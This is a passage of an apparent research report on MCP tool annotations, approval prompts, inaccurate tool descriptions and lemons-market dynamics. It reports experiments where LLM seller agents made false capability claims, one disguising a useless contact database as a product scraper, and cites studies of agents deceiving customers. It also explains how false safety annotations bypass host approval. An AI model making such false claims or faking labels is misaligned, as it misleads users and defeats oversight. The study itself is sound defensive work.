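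This also changes the risk that a host faces. In the running example, one tool in ten is unsafe, and so far that has also been the chance that a given call goes to an unsafe tool. The two are equal only if the model chooses safe and unsafe tools equally often. Suppose ten similar tools compete for a call, one of them is unsafe, and only its author adds the praise. If the odds multiply in the same way in a longer list, which Wang did not test directly, the unsafe tool gets

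10 / (10 + 9) = 53%

of the calls. If only one tool in a hundred were unsafe, the host would normally run every tool without asking, because 1% is below its 2% threshold. With praise on the unsafe tool alone, that tool gets 10/109 of the calls, or 9%, and the host should ask before every one. A count of unsafe tools in a registry can therefore badly understate how often an agent will call one.

### Doubt as a setting

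The host's approval rule is separate from the model and uses annotations instead of free text, so superlatives in a tool's description don't affect it. Its developers can decide in advance how much doubt to build into it. For example, they could have it skip the approval prompt for a tool marked read-only only if the server belongs to the user's employer, and treat every missing annotation as a sign of danger.

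Setting this in advance matters because authors respond to the scepticism they expect. The senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment withheld more when they expected lenient receivers. If a host publishes its rule, an author can see before releasing a tool how an omitted annotation will count against it. A model's scepticism is much harder to anticipate, because it differs between models and a new version can change it unintentionally. Models can even respond in opposite ways to irrelevant features of a list. Given two neutral descriptions, Claude favoured the tool listed second, while the other models Wang tested favoured the one listed first.

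A fixed rule can also accept claims without checking them. Codex CLI's default rule accepts certain combinations of annotations from any server, so a server's author can read the rule and learn which values will remove the prompt. This rule is easier to exploit than a model that only tends to favour tools with flattering descriptions, because the false claim works every time. But the developers can correct the rule with a few lines of code, whereas making a model more sceptical may require retraining it or rewriting every description it reads.

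A sceptical approval rule only ensures that the user gets a prompt. The model can still choose a badly behaved tool, and a user who trusts that choice may approve the call without much thought. Some hosts, such as Qwen Code, also give up part of the rule's advantage by letting a language model decide which calls need approval. If that model reads the server's description, the server's author can try to persuade it too. The host can show the model only the tool's name and the inputs to the call, but the author chose the name too.

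## How accurate are tool descriptions and annotations today?

An approval rule based on annotations helps only if servers send them and few of the reassuring ones are false. In 2026 several research groups counted the annotations on real servers and compared tool descriptions with the code behind them. False annotations are harder to count because someone has to read the code of each labelled tool. The most useful estimate is an indirect one from Yao and colleagues' study of hosts.

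### How many tools have annotations

The official MCP registry is a public list where anyone can publish a server. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, copied it on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list from each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address. Just over half, 4,838, returned at least one tool. The researchers recorded the four hints for all 98,291 tools without calling any of them.

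Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four. But one publisher supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and set all four hints on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of 7,258 active servers that users install from npm, a JavaScript package registry, and run on their own machines. Afsar tried to start each server once, without credentials or repairs, and 195 responded properly. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 58.8% had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so studies of well-known servers make annotations look more common than they are.

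*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports an even lower share, with annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

| Tools counted | Number of tools | Share with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Random draw of npm servers | 2,766 | 41.2% |
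| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

In Afsar's draw, 72 servers annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and one offered no tools. No server annotated only some of its tools, though a sample of this size can't rule out that up to 1.5% of servers do. In the disclosure models, silence is a sign of danger because authors decide separately about each tool and stay silent about the bad ones. These authors apparently decided once for the whole server, so a missing annotation reflects the author's habits and doesn't help a host tell which of the server's tools are dangerous.

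Afsar also found no fatal errors in any of the 2,766 input schemas. Developers soon notice a broken schema because it can stop a tool from working, but a missing hint breaks nothing, and most hosts would not have used it.

### Why a template's labels say little

Each of the four hints can be true, false or absent, so there are 81 possible combinations. Trofimov and Novikov found that 39.9% of all tools were marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Without the largest publisher's tools, that share drops to 7.3%, and the most common combination is no annotation at all. These figures imply that about four in five of that publisher's tools are marked read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world.

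The labels may well be accurate, since the publisher may mostly offer lookups. But a host learns nothing about a tool from a label that the template would have given it anyway, so it is left with its prior, as it is when every author claims safety. The count of 44,227 tools is also misleading because the template reflects one publisher's choices. Checking those tools would show little about how carefully thousands of other authors fill in their annotations.

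A template carries more information if its values depend on what each tool does. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* fills in annotations in steps, starting with a general default and then applying values for the tool's type, its category and finally the tool itself. For database queries, readOnlyHint is true by default. That is right for most queries, but a developer who adds a database tool that writes and forgets to override the default would publish it as read-only. If the developer forgot to set the hint under MCP's own defaults, a host that follows the specification would treat the tool as destructive.

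Authors set destructiveHint on 65.8% of tools, but that figure overstates how often the hint is meaningful, for a similar reason. Most of these tools are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. It applies to only 12.9% of all tools: 3.1% are marked as destructive, and 9.8% as making only non-destructive changes. Leaving out the largest publisher barely changes these shares.

Among tools not annotated as read-only, about three times as many are annotated non-destructive as destructive. Many of the non-destructive annotations may be true, because plenty of tools only add data. But when Yao and colleagues had two language models list every tool in 40 randomly chosen repositories, 319 of the 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive by their definition. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own, although the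 margin of error runs from 43% to 88%. This fits the prediction that tool authors rarely admit danger when doing so would trigger a prompt, but it fits simple neglect equally well.

### Comparing descriptions with code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether tools do what their descriptions say. The study covers servers written in Python, the most common language for MCP servers. The researchers' program collects each tool's description and the code that runs when a model calls the tool, including the project's own functions up to three calls deep. It also records sensitive operations such as network requests.

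A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the code. The framing of a question tends to sway a model's answer, so the program asks once whether the two match and once whether they conflict. If the answers differ, the program uses another prompt to weigh the reasons given for each. On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, the first question alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the inconsistencies it flagged were not real.

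The program extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and judged 1,907 of the tools inconsistent, which is 9.93% of the total, or 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a description to check. It flagged at least one tool on 775 servers (35%).

The 400 hand-checked tools consisted of 200 that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed. The researchers found 8 false alarms and 5 misses, which gives a precision of 96.0% (the share of alarms that are correct) and a recall of 97.5% (the share of inconsistencies caught). This overstates recall on the full data, because half the sample was flagged, compared with only about one in nine of all described tools. If the program missed inconsistencies at the same rate, 5 in 200, across all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 378. It would then have caught about 83% of all inconsistencies, and about 13% of described tools would have one. This estimate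 is imprecise because it is based on only five misses.

The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, was overclaiming, where the description includes something the code doesn't do. For example, a tool described as searching local and cloud files might search only local ones. Undeclared side effects accounted for 24.8%. In one of the researchers' examples, a weather tool also stores the city the user asked about and reports the query to an analytics service. In the remaining 39.8%, the description left out some of the tool's functions, described a different task from the one the tool did, or was too vague to check.

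Undeclared side effects matter more for approval than overclaiming does. A user who runs an overclaiming tool without an approval prompt mostly gets a worse result than expected, while an undeclared side effect can do harm that nobody agreed to. Side effects alone affect 2.8% of described tools. Adding the remaining 39.8% of faults, some of which hide dangerous functions while others are merely vague, raises the share to 7.2%. So between about 3% and 7% of described tools have the kind of inaccuracy that could hide a risk from the user.

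Inaccurate descriptions are also concentrated on a small share of servers. The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.3% of the total but accounted for 60% of the cases. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common fault. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared coding habits and templates explain this. A host that discovers one inaccurate description therefore has reason to doubt the descriptions of the server's other tools.

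### Why the measured rates differ

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 10,240 servers with their README files and manifests, the documents that introduce a project to its users. A language model listed the functions it found in the code and in the documents, and a program measured how well the two lists matched. The match was complete for 5,303 servers and at least 80% for another 3,544. It was below 80% for the remaining 1,393 servers, or 13.6% of the total.

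Some of these gaps were serious. The documentation for a Longport trading platform server didn't mention its functions for placing and canceling real orders. Another server's documentation described read-only access to GitHub, but the server had a function that changed users' information.

The similarity between Li and colleagues' 13% and Shi and colleagues' 9.93% is a coincidence, because the first is a share of servers and the second a share of tools. Counted by server, Shi and colleagues' figure is 35%, since one inconsistent tool is enough to include a server. Li and colleagues tolerate small gaps, and their figure would have been 48% if they had counted every server without a complete match.

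They also ignore features that the author claims but never built, which they don't consider a threat, whereas overclaiming was the largest single fault in the other study. The documents differ too. A README is written for people, and it can omit a function that is fully described to the model in the tool description. The methods also catch different cases. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt Li and colleagues' method from its published description, it found 90 of 197 inconsistencies that they had confirmed by hand.

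The reported rate of inaccuracy depends on how a study defines it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found tools with wrongly explained parameters on 3,449 of 10,831 servers in *From Docs to Descriptions*. *SkillConsist* (2026) covers agent skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Human reviewers found inconsistencies in 259 of the 500 most downloaded skills on the site ClawHub.

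| Study | What counts as inaccurate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Tool whose description and code disagree | 11% of described tools |
| Shi and colleagues | Server with at least one such tool | 35% of servers |
| Li and colleagues | Server whose documents match less than 80% of its functions | 13% of servers |
| Wang and colleagues | Server that explains a parameter wrongly | 32% of servers |
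| *SkillConsist* | Skill with any inconsistency | 52% of skills |

Choosing popular servers doesn't avoid the problem. In Li and colleagues' data, 14% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars had a match below 80%, compared with about 25% (26 of 105) of those with at least 1,000 stars. But none of the 19 most popular servers had a match below 40%, so the worst cases may be rarer among them.

An inaccurate description may not cause trouble. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) points out that reading a skill's files cannot show whether an agent will ever reach the inconsistent part or what it will do there. All these studies also compare text with code. A tool can have an accurate description and a false readOnlyHint, so the rates in the table don't measure the share of annotations that are false.

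### False safety labels and the 18% limit

In the running example, a host gains from trusting labels as long as fewer than about 18% of unsafe tools are falsely labelled "safe". The closest real figure comes from Yao and colleagues. They estimate that if hosts asked for approval before running any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, falsely labelled destructive tools would still run without approval in 5.4% of host-tool pairs.

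To find destructive tools, the researchers took 1,000 of the registry's GitHub repositories, including the 200 with the most stars. A program flagged tools that might be destructive based on their names, annotations, descriptions and confirmation code. Two language models then read the code of 366 flagged tools, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 of the tools as destructive, and the 5.4% figure is based on those 269.

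However, the program flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive tools in the 40 repositories that the models read in full. Adding the missed tools raises the unapproved share to at least 10.6%. A destructive annotation was one of the signs that led the program to flag a tool, so the flagged tools were probably labelled honestly more often than the missed ones, which would explain the increase.

The table uses each percentage as the share of unsafe tools with a false label. As in the running example, one tool in ten is unsafe, every safe tool has a truthful label, and each prompt counts as a loss of 1.

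| Unsafe tools labelled safe | Chance that a labelled tool is unsafe | Average loss if harm is 50 | Average loss if harm is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.36 | 2.79 |
| 10.6% | 1.2% | 0.62 | 5.39 |

Always asking gives an average loss of 1. If an unsafe call does harm of 50, both estimates are well below the 18% limit, so trusting the labels gives a lower average loss than always asking. If the harm is 500, the limit falls to 1.8%, and the lower estimate is three times the limit and the higher one nearly six times. On these figures, a host could trust the labels on tools that can do only limited harm, such as ruining an afternoon's work, but not on tools that can empty a bank account.

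### How far the comparison can be trusted

The estimates are shares of host-tool pairs, not of tools, so the same tool can count as approved on a host that relays its confirmation question and as unapproved on one that doesn't. This probably matters little for the lower estimate, which is 5.4% both for the 25 applications and for all 41 hosts. A bigger problem is that counting pairs or tools ignores use, so a destructive tool that thousands of people call every day counts no more than a similar one that nobody has installed.

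Some of the false labels may be honest disagreements about what counts as destructive. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but MCP defines a destructive change as one that does more than add something, so the developer of an email tool could reasonably mark it as non-destructive. Two people who rechecked a sample of the models' labels also considered some of the actions labelled destructive to be reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Excluding such actions would remove about 12% of the destructive tools. If these are often the tools that developers marked as safe, much of the 5.4% is not false.

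Correcting other errors would raise the estimates. The 10.6% assumes that tools the program never found have no annotations. In the 40 repositories, the program never found 131 of the 319 destructive tools, and it found another 134 without flagging them. If the 131 had false safety labels as often as the 134, the total would be about 20%, over the limit. This calculation uses raw counts from a small sample and ignores the study's weights, so it shows only how far the true figure could exceed the "at least" figure.

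The 18% limit is also generous because it assumes that every safe tool has a label, while between a quarter and four-fifths of the tools in the counts above had none. If half of the safe tools are labelled, the limit falls to 9%, between the two estimates. If instead every safe tool is labelled but one tool in five is unsafe rather than one in ten, the limit falls to 8%. One in five is close to the share of destructive tools in the 40 repositories. With both changes the limit is 4%, and even the lower estimate is above it. The second adjustment may go too far, because users often want something deleted, so a destructive tool isn't necessarily unsafe in the running example's sense.

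Safety labels are least reliable on tools that already look dangerous. Of the 366 flagged tools, 269 (73%) were destructive. About 17% of the harmless flagged tools would run without a prompt under the same rule, so roughly that share must have a reassuring annotation. Out of 1,000 flagged tools, about 40 destructive ones and 46 harmless ones would then be labelled safe, so nearly half of the flagged tools with that label would be destructive. A host should therefore prompt before running a tool called "drop database", whatever its annotations. The 73% is again a raw count, but the result is so far above the host's 2% threshold that a more careful figure would hardly change this advice.

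### Labels that nobody has much reason to fake

According to the Model Context Protocol, annotations are most commonly used today to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. Few hosts yet skip a prompt because of a reassuring annotation, so today's false annotations are probably mostly mistakes. They could become more common if tool developers started to gain from lying.

The margin isn't large. If 5.4 of every 100 unsafe tools have false labels, another 13 per 100 would bring the running example to its limit. If 10.6 do, another 8 per 100 would be enough. An author can add a false label by changing a single value, and a template can add thousands at once.

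Servers change often enough for this to happen quickly. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version in the registry. Between versions, 51.1% had changed their registry description, the packages they install or their remote address, and 4.2% had moved to a different remote host under the same name. Change is less common across all servers. In a study by Bharti, cited by Afsar, only 8.6% of 19,099 servers rewrote their descriptions over 89 days.

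Neither figure covers annotations. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. The registry's history would therefore not show whether developers began marking their tools as read-only after a popular host stopped prompting for such tools. To detect that change, someone would have to save the servers' tool lists before and after the host's new rule and compare them.

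## What happens when servers compete to be chosen?

A host often has several tools that could do the same job, and its model picks one mainly by name and description. Authors already have a reason to overstate, which is to avoid the approval prompt. Competition gives them a second, because a tool that no model picks earns nothing. Competition might reward authors who make good tools or drive them out of the market.

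*The Market for "Lemons"* (George Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad used cars, shows how the second outcome can happen. Suppose a car's quality q is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Its owner will sell for q or more, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5q, so every car would sell. But buyers can't see the quality. If every car is for sale, the average quality is 0.5 and buyers pay at most 0.75, so owners of cars better than 0.75 withdraw them. The remaining cars average 0.375, so buyers now pay at most about 0.56, and more owners withdraw. The price falls by a quarter each round until nobody trades.

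Unraveling in the disclosure models also starts because the owners of the best goods are unhappy about being treated as average. They respond by proving their quality in those models, but leave the market here because they have no proof.

### Why nobody pays to be reliable

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this idea to agents that advertise their skills through MCP and similar protocols. In the model, a good server completes a task with probability r_H and a bad one with the lower probability r_L. A share λ of servers are good. Callers see a server's advertisement but not its type, and a server earns more from callers the more reliable they believe it is. Advertising is free, and any server can make any claim.

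Mittal's first theorem is that free claims cannot separate the two types. Suppose two advertisements led callers to different beliefs. A server using the less favourable one could switch to the other at no cost and earn more, so this can't be an equilibrium. Every advertisement in use must therefore lead to the same belief, which by Bayes' rule is the average reliability of all servers:

λ × r_H + (1 − λ) × r_L.

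If good servers succeed 92% of the time, bad ones succeed 55% of the time and half of all servers are good, callers expect a 73.5% success rate from every server.

This is the pooling result from the running example, without the approval threshold. The model also lets each server choose whether to pay to become good before it advertises. A single server hardly affects the average, so callers expect 73.5% reliability from it whether it pays or not, and it does better to keep the money. Every server faces the same choice, so none pays, the share of good servers falls to zero, and reliability falls to 55%.

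The running example fixed the share of unsafe tools at one in ten. Mittal's argument suggests that this share depends partly on what authors can gain from being careful. If a host asks about every tool regardless of its label, an author who spends a week making a tool safe gets the same prompts as one who doesn't bother.

Good servers may also leave, as owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model. Suppose each server earns an amount equal to the reliability callers expect of it, and a good server could earn 0.8 elsewhere. Good servers stay only if 0.55 + 0.37λ is at least 0.8, which requires at least 68% of servers to be good. If the share is smaller, all the good servers leave, and callers correctly expect a reliability of 0.55 from the rest.

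The investment result depends on the assumption that callers reward a server only for what they believe about it in advance. If callers notice failures and go elsewhere, a server has a reason to be reliable even if nobody believes its description. Mittal doesn't deny this, and a second theorem shows that honest claims can return once a server loses more by keeping up a false claim than it gains.

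Mittal also simulated such a market. Half of the servers started out reliable, but with free advertising, almost none of them still invested in reliability after a few rounds. Mittal chose the success rates of 55% and 92%, and the simulation used no language model or real server. Mittal acknowledges that it illustrates the proofs and doesn't test how real servers behave.

### Ten tools, 360 questions

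*Toolflation* (October 2026) comes much closer to a real test. Tang and colleagues built markets from tools on the Apify store, where vendors sell programs that extract data from websites. They searched the store for "amazon" and "instagram" and kept the ten most used tools for each search, with at most one per vendor.

For each platform, they chose 30 targets, such as particular products or accounts, and 12 fields, such as price or follower count. Each pairing of a target with a field made one question, giving 360 per platform. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every target and recorded which fields it returned, so they knew which tools could answer which questions.

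The tools varied widely in how many questions they could answer. On Amazon, the best one could answer 92% and four could answer none, partly because the store's search had turned up review scrapers and a database of sellers' contact details. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one that always chose the right tool would succeed 98% of the time. For Instagram, the figures were 35% and 94%.

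The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer received ten tool descriptions of at most 300 characters each, in random order and under code names, and picked one tool. It received no prices, vendor names or ratings, and had no memory of the other questions.

Each tool also had a seller agent, a language model that could rewrite the tool's description before every round. The agent received the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real output record. It also received all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool in the last round. Its only objective, given in a single sentence, was to get its tool selected more often in the next round. The instructions contained no encouragement to exaggerate and no request to be honest.

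The 20 markets covered every combination of five seller models, two buyers and two platforms. Each market had ten sellers, all running on the same model. In the first round, buyers chose from the vendors' original descriptions. The sellers then had 19 chances to rewrite them.

### More claims, some of them true

Tang and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the seller said the tool returned a field that was missing from the output record the seller had been shown. They counted a field as overclaimed if the tool returned it for fewer than half of the targets. Suppose a tool's sample record includes a price, but the tool finds prices for only 10 of the 30 products. A seller that advertises prices is then overclaiming in good faith, whereas it would be making the claim up if the sample record had no price.

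Gemini 3.8 Flash read the descriptions and listed the fields they mentioned. It was also one of the seller models, but a second judge from another vendor agreed on at least 97% of the decisions in a random sample.

In all 20 markets, sellers claimed more fields than the vendors had, and under every model some of the added claims were false. On Amazon, the original descriptions averaged 0.4 overclaimed fields each. By the last five rounds, this had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unsupported claims hardly increased under those four models, but under Gemini about half of the claimed fields were missing from the record the seller had seen.

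The table shows how often buyers chose the most capable tool and how often they got an answer, averaged over the last five rounds. The ranges cover the two buyers.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share, Amazon | Buyers' success, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram | Buyers' success, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors (first round) | 63% | 87–89% | 80% | 74–80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% | 75% | 78–92% |
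| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% | 65% | 89–92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% | 43% | 90–93% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% | 86% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% | 16% | 40% |

In the 16 markets without Gemini sellers, buyers never ended more than seven points below where they started, and in 11 they ended higher. Many of the new claims were true, and a description that lists a tool's fields helps a buyer more than one that promises complete data.

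False claims were still common in those markets. On Amazon, roughly a third to a half of sellers' claims about which fields they provided were false. This did little damage because the descriptions still showed what kind of tool each one was. Even when a product scraper exaggerated its list of fields, buyers could tell it apart from the contact database. Buyers sent at most 18 of the 7,200 questions in each market to tools that could answer almost nothing.

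Gemini sellers copied the most popular descriptions. Word overlap between descriptions rose from 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one Amazon round six tools opened with the same sentence, copied from a product scraper. The buyers then picked the first tool in the list in 61–79% of cases. Because the order was random, their success on Amazon fell almost to chance.

A false description won customers for the contact database, which could answer none of the 360 questions. In the market with Gemini sellers and Claude Code as the buyer, its seller at first described it accurately, and nobody chose it. From the fourth rewrite, the seller presented it as a product scraper, and buyers chose it as many as 53 times a round. The seller twice went back to describing a contact database, and each time buyers stopped choosing the tool until the seller resumed the false description.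 Under the other four seller models, the same tool ended with an accurate description and no customers.

### The theory's missing variable

Every seller in these markets wanted to be chosen whatever its tool could do, and claims were free to make and impossible for buyers to check. Under these conditions, Mittal's first theorem predicts that descriptions will give buyers no useful information. The four markets with Gemini sellers came close to that prediction. Sellers in the other 16 had the same incentives, instructions and information, but their descriptions stayed useful.

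The 16 markets don't contradict the theorem, because they weren't in equilibrium. The contact database's seller could have gained customers by lying but didn't. Tang and colleagues conclude that only the sellers' restraint protected the buyers. Other explanations fit less well. Lack of effort doesn't explain the restraint, because Claude Opus 5, Grok and DeepSeek rewrote their descriptions in at least 98% of their turns, while Gemini rewrote least often. The sellers probably also knew what attracted customers, since they could all see which descriptions were winning. Some models may have seen the opportunity less clearly than Gemini did, which is harder to rule out because the experiment measured what sellers wrote and not why.

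The models mostly avoided adding new falsehoods, but none of them removed the unsupported claims already in the vendors' descriptions.

Other experiments also find that honesty under commercial pressure depends on the model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checked that each of 18 models knew the right answer, then put them in charge of customer service and gave them a business reason to deny customers what they were owed. Some rarely made false claims, while others did so in several kinds of business. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 12.6% of 2,583 emails between competing businesses run by language models were misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims. Misalignment had no relation to the models' capability rank.

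If sellers' restraint keeps a market informative, a single unrestrained seller could do a lot of damage. Tang and colleagues didn't mix seller models, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. With the vendors' descriptions, the best Amazon tool received 63% of the choices. Suppose the contact database copied that tool's description word for word while the other sellers stayed honest. If buyers split their choices evenly between the two, the database would get about 31%, or 113 picks a round. This is more than twice its best result in the market where everyone exaggerated, because a lie attracts more buyers when they still have reason to believe descriptions. Buyers' success would fall by about 29 points, from 88% to 59%.

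### One sentence about accuracy

Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer and changed only the sellers' instructions. One version added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what the tool returns. Another replaced their objective with a statement that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. The table shows averages over the last five of these rounds, and over the same rounds for the original instructions.

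| Instruction | Unsupported claims, Gemini sellers | Buyers' success, Gemini sellers | Buyers' success, GPT-5.6 Sol sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be selected more often | 3.9 | 41% | 92% |
| The same, plus the accuracy sentence | 0.8 | 94% | 93% |
| Revenue depends on being selected | 5.4 | 30% | 92% |

With the added sentence, Gemini's descriptions served buyers better than the vendors' own had. Gemini could evidently write accurate descriptions but did not by default. Neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is further evidence that some models hold back without being told to.

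Other sellers have been harder to keep honest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four older models write listings for products from real brand catalogues. Under pressure to beat their competitors, the models invented 63–80% of the attributes they added, even when told to be honest. None of six wordings of that instruction reliably solved the problem. Only a warning that described the reputation penalty made much difference, and only for two of the models.

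The newer models in *Toolflation* may follow instructions more closely, but the instructions also differed. Tang and colleagues added their sentence about accuracy to the neutral objective but not to the revenue one, while Yang and colleagues combined an instruction to be honest with pressure to win. A vendor that wants sales could well apply the same pressure.

Vendors also decide whether to include an accuracy sentence in the instructions for writing a description, and a host can't see those instructions. If every other vendor is honest, a vendor with a weak tool gains most by leaving the sentence out. The sentence is useful to a vendor that already wants to be accurate, but a host can't rely on it being there.

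### Rewards for the better tool

In Mittal's model, tool authors stop investing in reliability when it no longer earns them more. *Toolflation* can't test this directly, because its sellers could change only the descriptions and no tool could leave the market, but it does show how much being the best tool was worth. If choices among the ten tools were random, each would be chosen 10% of the time. With Gemini sellers on Amazon, the most capable tool, which could answer 92% of the questions, was chosen 11% of the time, so its vendor earned almost nothing extra for that capability.

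The most capable tool can lose share even when buyers are well served. It lost at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. With DeepSeek as the seller model on Amazon, its share fell from 63% to 21%, but buyers still got answers to nearly nine in ten questions because they switched to other capable tools. With GPT-5.6 Sol on Amazon, the most capable tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's, so its vendor's income would have depended more on which agent was buying than on how good the tool was.

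An honest vendor that doesn't praise its own tool also loses calls. If nine equally good rivals all used praise, Wang's estimate for GPT-5.4-mini implies that the vendor's tool would get 1.1% of the calls instead of 10%.

Wang proves that if all the tools are equally good, this incentive disappears when a registry rewrites every description in the same neutral form and shuffles the list. When the tools differ in quality, buyers also need accurate facts about the differences. In the Gemini markets, where the descriptions were nearly alike and the list was shuffled, buyers did about as badly as if they had picked at random.

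### What the experiment leaves out

*Toolflation* leaves out the prices, reputations and returning customers found in real markets. Its buyers couldn't try a second tool when the first returned nothing. A coding agent that asks for a price and gets an empty field can usually tell that something went wrong, and a host that records such failures could stop calling the tool, so the contact database would probably soon lose its customers in a real market.

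Reputation isn't a complete solution, however. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which buyers rated sellers after each purchase. Sellers still misrepresented the quality of their goods when ratings were the only check on them. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than those in *Toolflation*, so the result shows that ratings can fail, but not how often they fail with current models.

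Prices could help buyers identify good tools, or they could drive those tools out of the market. A vendor with a good tool might offer a free trial because it expects customers to stay. But if buyers can't tell good tools from bad ones, they may choose the cheapest, and the vendors who spend most on reliability would be the first to leave, like the sellers of the best used cars in Akerlof's model.

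The choice of products also matters. All ten tools in each market described themselves as offering the same kind of data, which left few honest ways to stand out. Yang and colleagues found that invented attributes were rare when a merchant had a distinctive product and much more common when many merchants sold the same one. A server that offers the only connection to a company's own database faces no such pressure to invent attributes.

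The severe result also comes from one version of one model, running in its vendor's own software. It shows that the collapse can happen without an attack or an instruction to deceive, but five models are too few to estimate how common the collapse would be.

### From being chosen to running unasked

*Toolflation* measured claims about what tools can do, while an approval prompt depends on whether the tools are safe. Probably only some of its findings carry over to readOnlyHint and the other reassuring annotations.

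The motive carries over where authors want to avoid prompts, but the competition is weaker. Only one tool can win a buyer's choice, but a host can skip the prompt for one tool without directly hurting the others, so authors don't have to keep outdoing each other. They also have an easier choice than the sellers in *Toolflation*, who had to find out which of many possible claims attracted buyers. An annotation has only two possible values, and its author can often look up the host's rule.

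Annotations probably have no equivalent of the harmless exaggeration in the 16 milder markets. A description with two false fields out of five is still informative, because the other three are true and the wording shows what kind of tool it is. An annotation has no such redundancy, so a single dishonest edit to readOnlyHint makes a dangerous tool's hint identical to a safe tool's. In *Toolflation*, dishonest descriptions became indistinguishable from honest ones only through wholesale copying.

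A buyer that receives no price knows the description was wrong, but it often doesn't notice a leak. Ratings and returning customers would therefore do less to correct false safety labels than false claims about data fields, so it matters more that whoever writes a safety label doesn't overstate how safe the server is.

Whether models show the same restraint with annotations is unknown, because Tang and colleagues didn't ask them to write any. Researchers could test this with the same method, by giving a model a tool's code and a reason to avoid prompts, then counting the annotations that the code contradicts. In the experiment, the models left existing false claims in place, so a model asked to improve a server's descriptions may not notice that a template has marked a tool that deletes data as read-only.

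Like praise, false claims about fields can send more calls to unsafe tools even if the annotations don't change. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the unsafe tools are exactly the ones that can answer almost nothing, such as fakes built only to collect users' data. In the 16 milder markets, such tools received at most 18 of 7,200 choices, or 0.25%. That is far below the running example's 2% threshold, so a host could run every call without asking. In the four Gemini markets, they received between 12% and 27%, so the host should ask every time. Even if only a quarter of those calls went to unsafe tools, the rate would be 3–7%, still above the threshold.

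## What happened when earlier software declared its own behaviour?

Few hosts yet let an annotation remove a prompt, so there is little evidence of how authors behave once many hosts do. But websites and apps have carried statements about their own data practices for more than twenty years, and researchers have checked many of them. One web browser acted on these statements automatically, much as Codex CLI now acts on annotations.

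### Cookie policies that a browser took at face value

In 2002, the World Wide Web Consortium published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard for stating a website's privacy practices in a form that software could read. A site could send a compact policy, a string of short codes, with each cookie. For instance, NID meant that the site kept nothing that could identify the visitor, and TEL meant that it used the data for telemarketing.

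Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to decide which cookies to keep. By default, it rejected any third-party cookie (one from a company other than the site the user was visiting) that came without a compact policy, or whose codes indicated that personal data was collected without giving the user a choice. The same combination made MCP's defaults easy to exploit in the earlier example, where a host assumes danger when nothing is declared but accepts an unverified claim of safety.

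For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. Their program checked for nonexistent codes, missing required codes and contradictory codes, all of which can be detected without knowing what a site does. It found at least one of these faults in 11,176 policies, or 34%. Internet Explorer would have let the cookies through in 98% of these cases, because it looked only for unacceptable codes. In 2009 Facebook's entire policy was the made-up code HONK, and a year later Amazon's was AMZN.

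The 34% counts malformed policies, so it leaves out any that were well formed but false. One well-formed policy appeared on 4,360 sites because a blog post had recommended it as a way to get cookies past any privacy setting. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of those sites. Fifteen had no human-readable privacy policy, and the policies on the other fifteen did not match the codes. If all 4,360 copies were false, the share of sites with a malformed or false policy rises from 34% to 47%.

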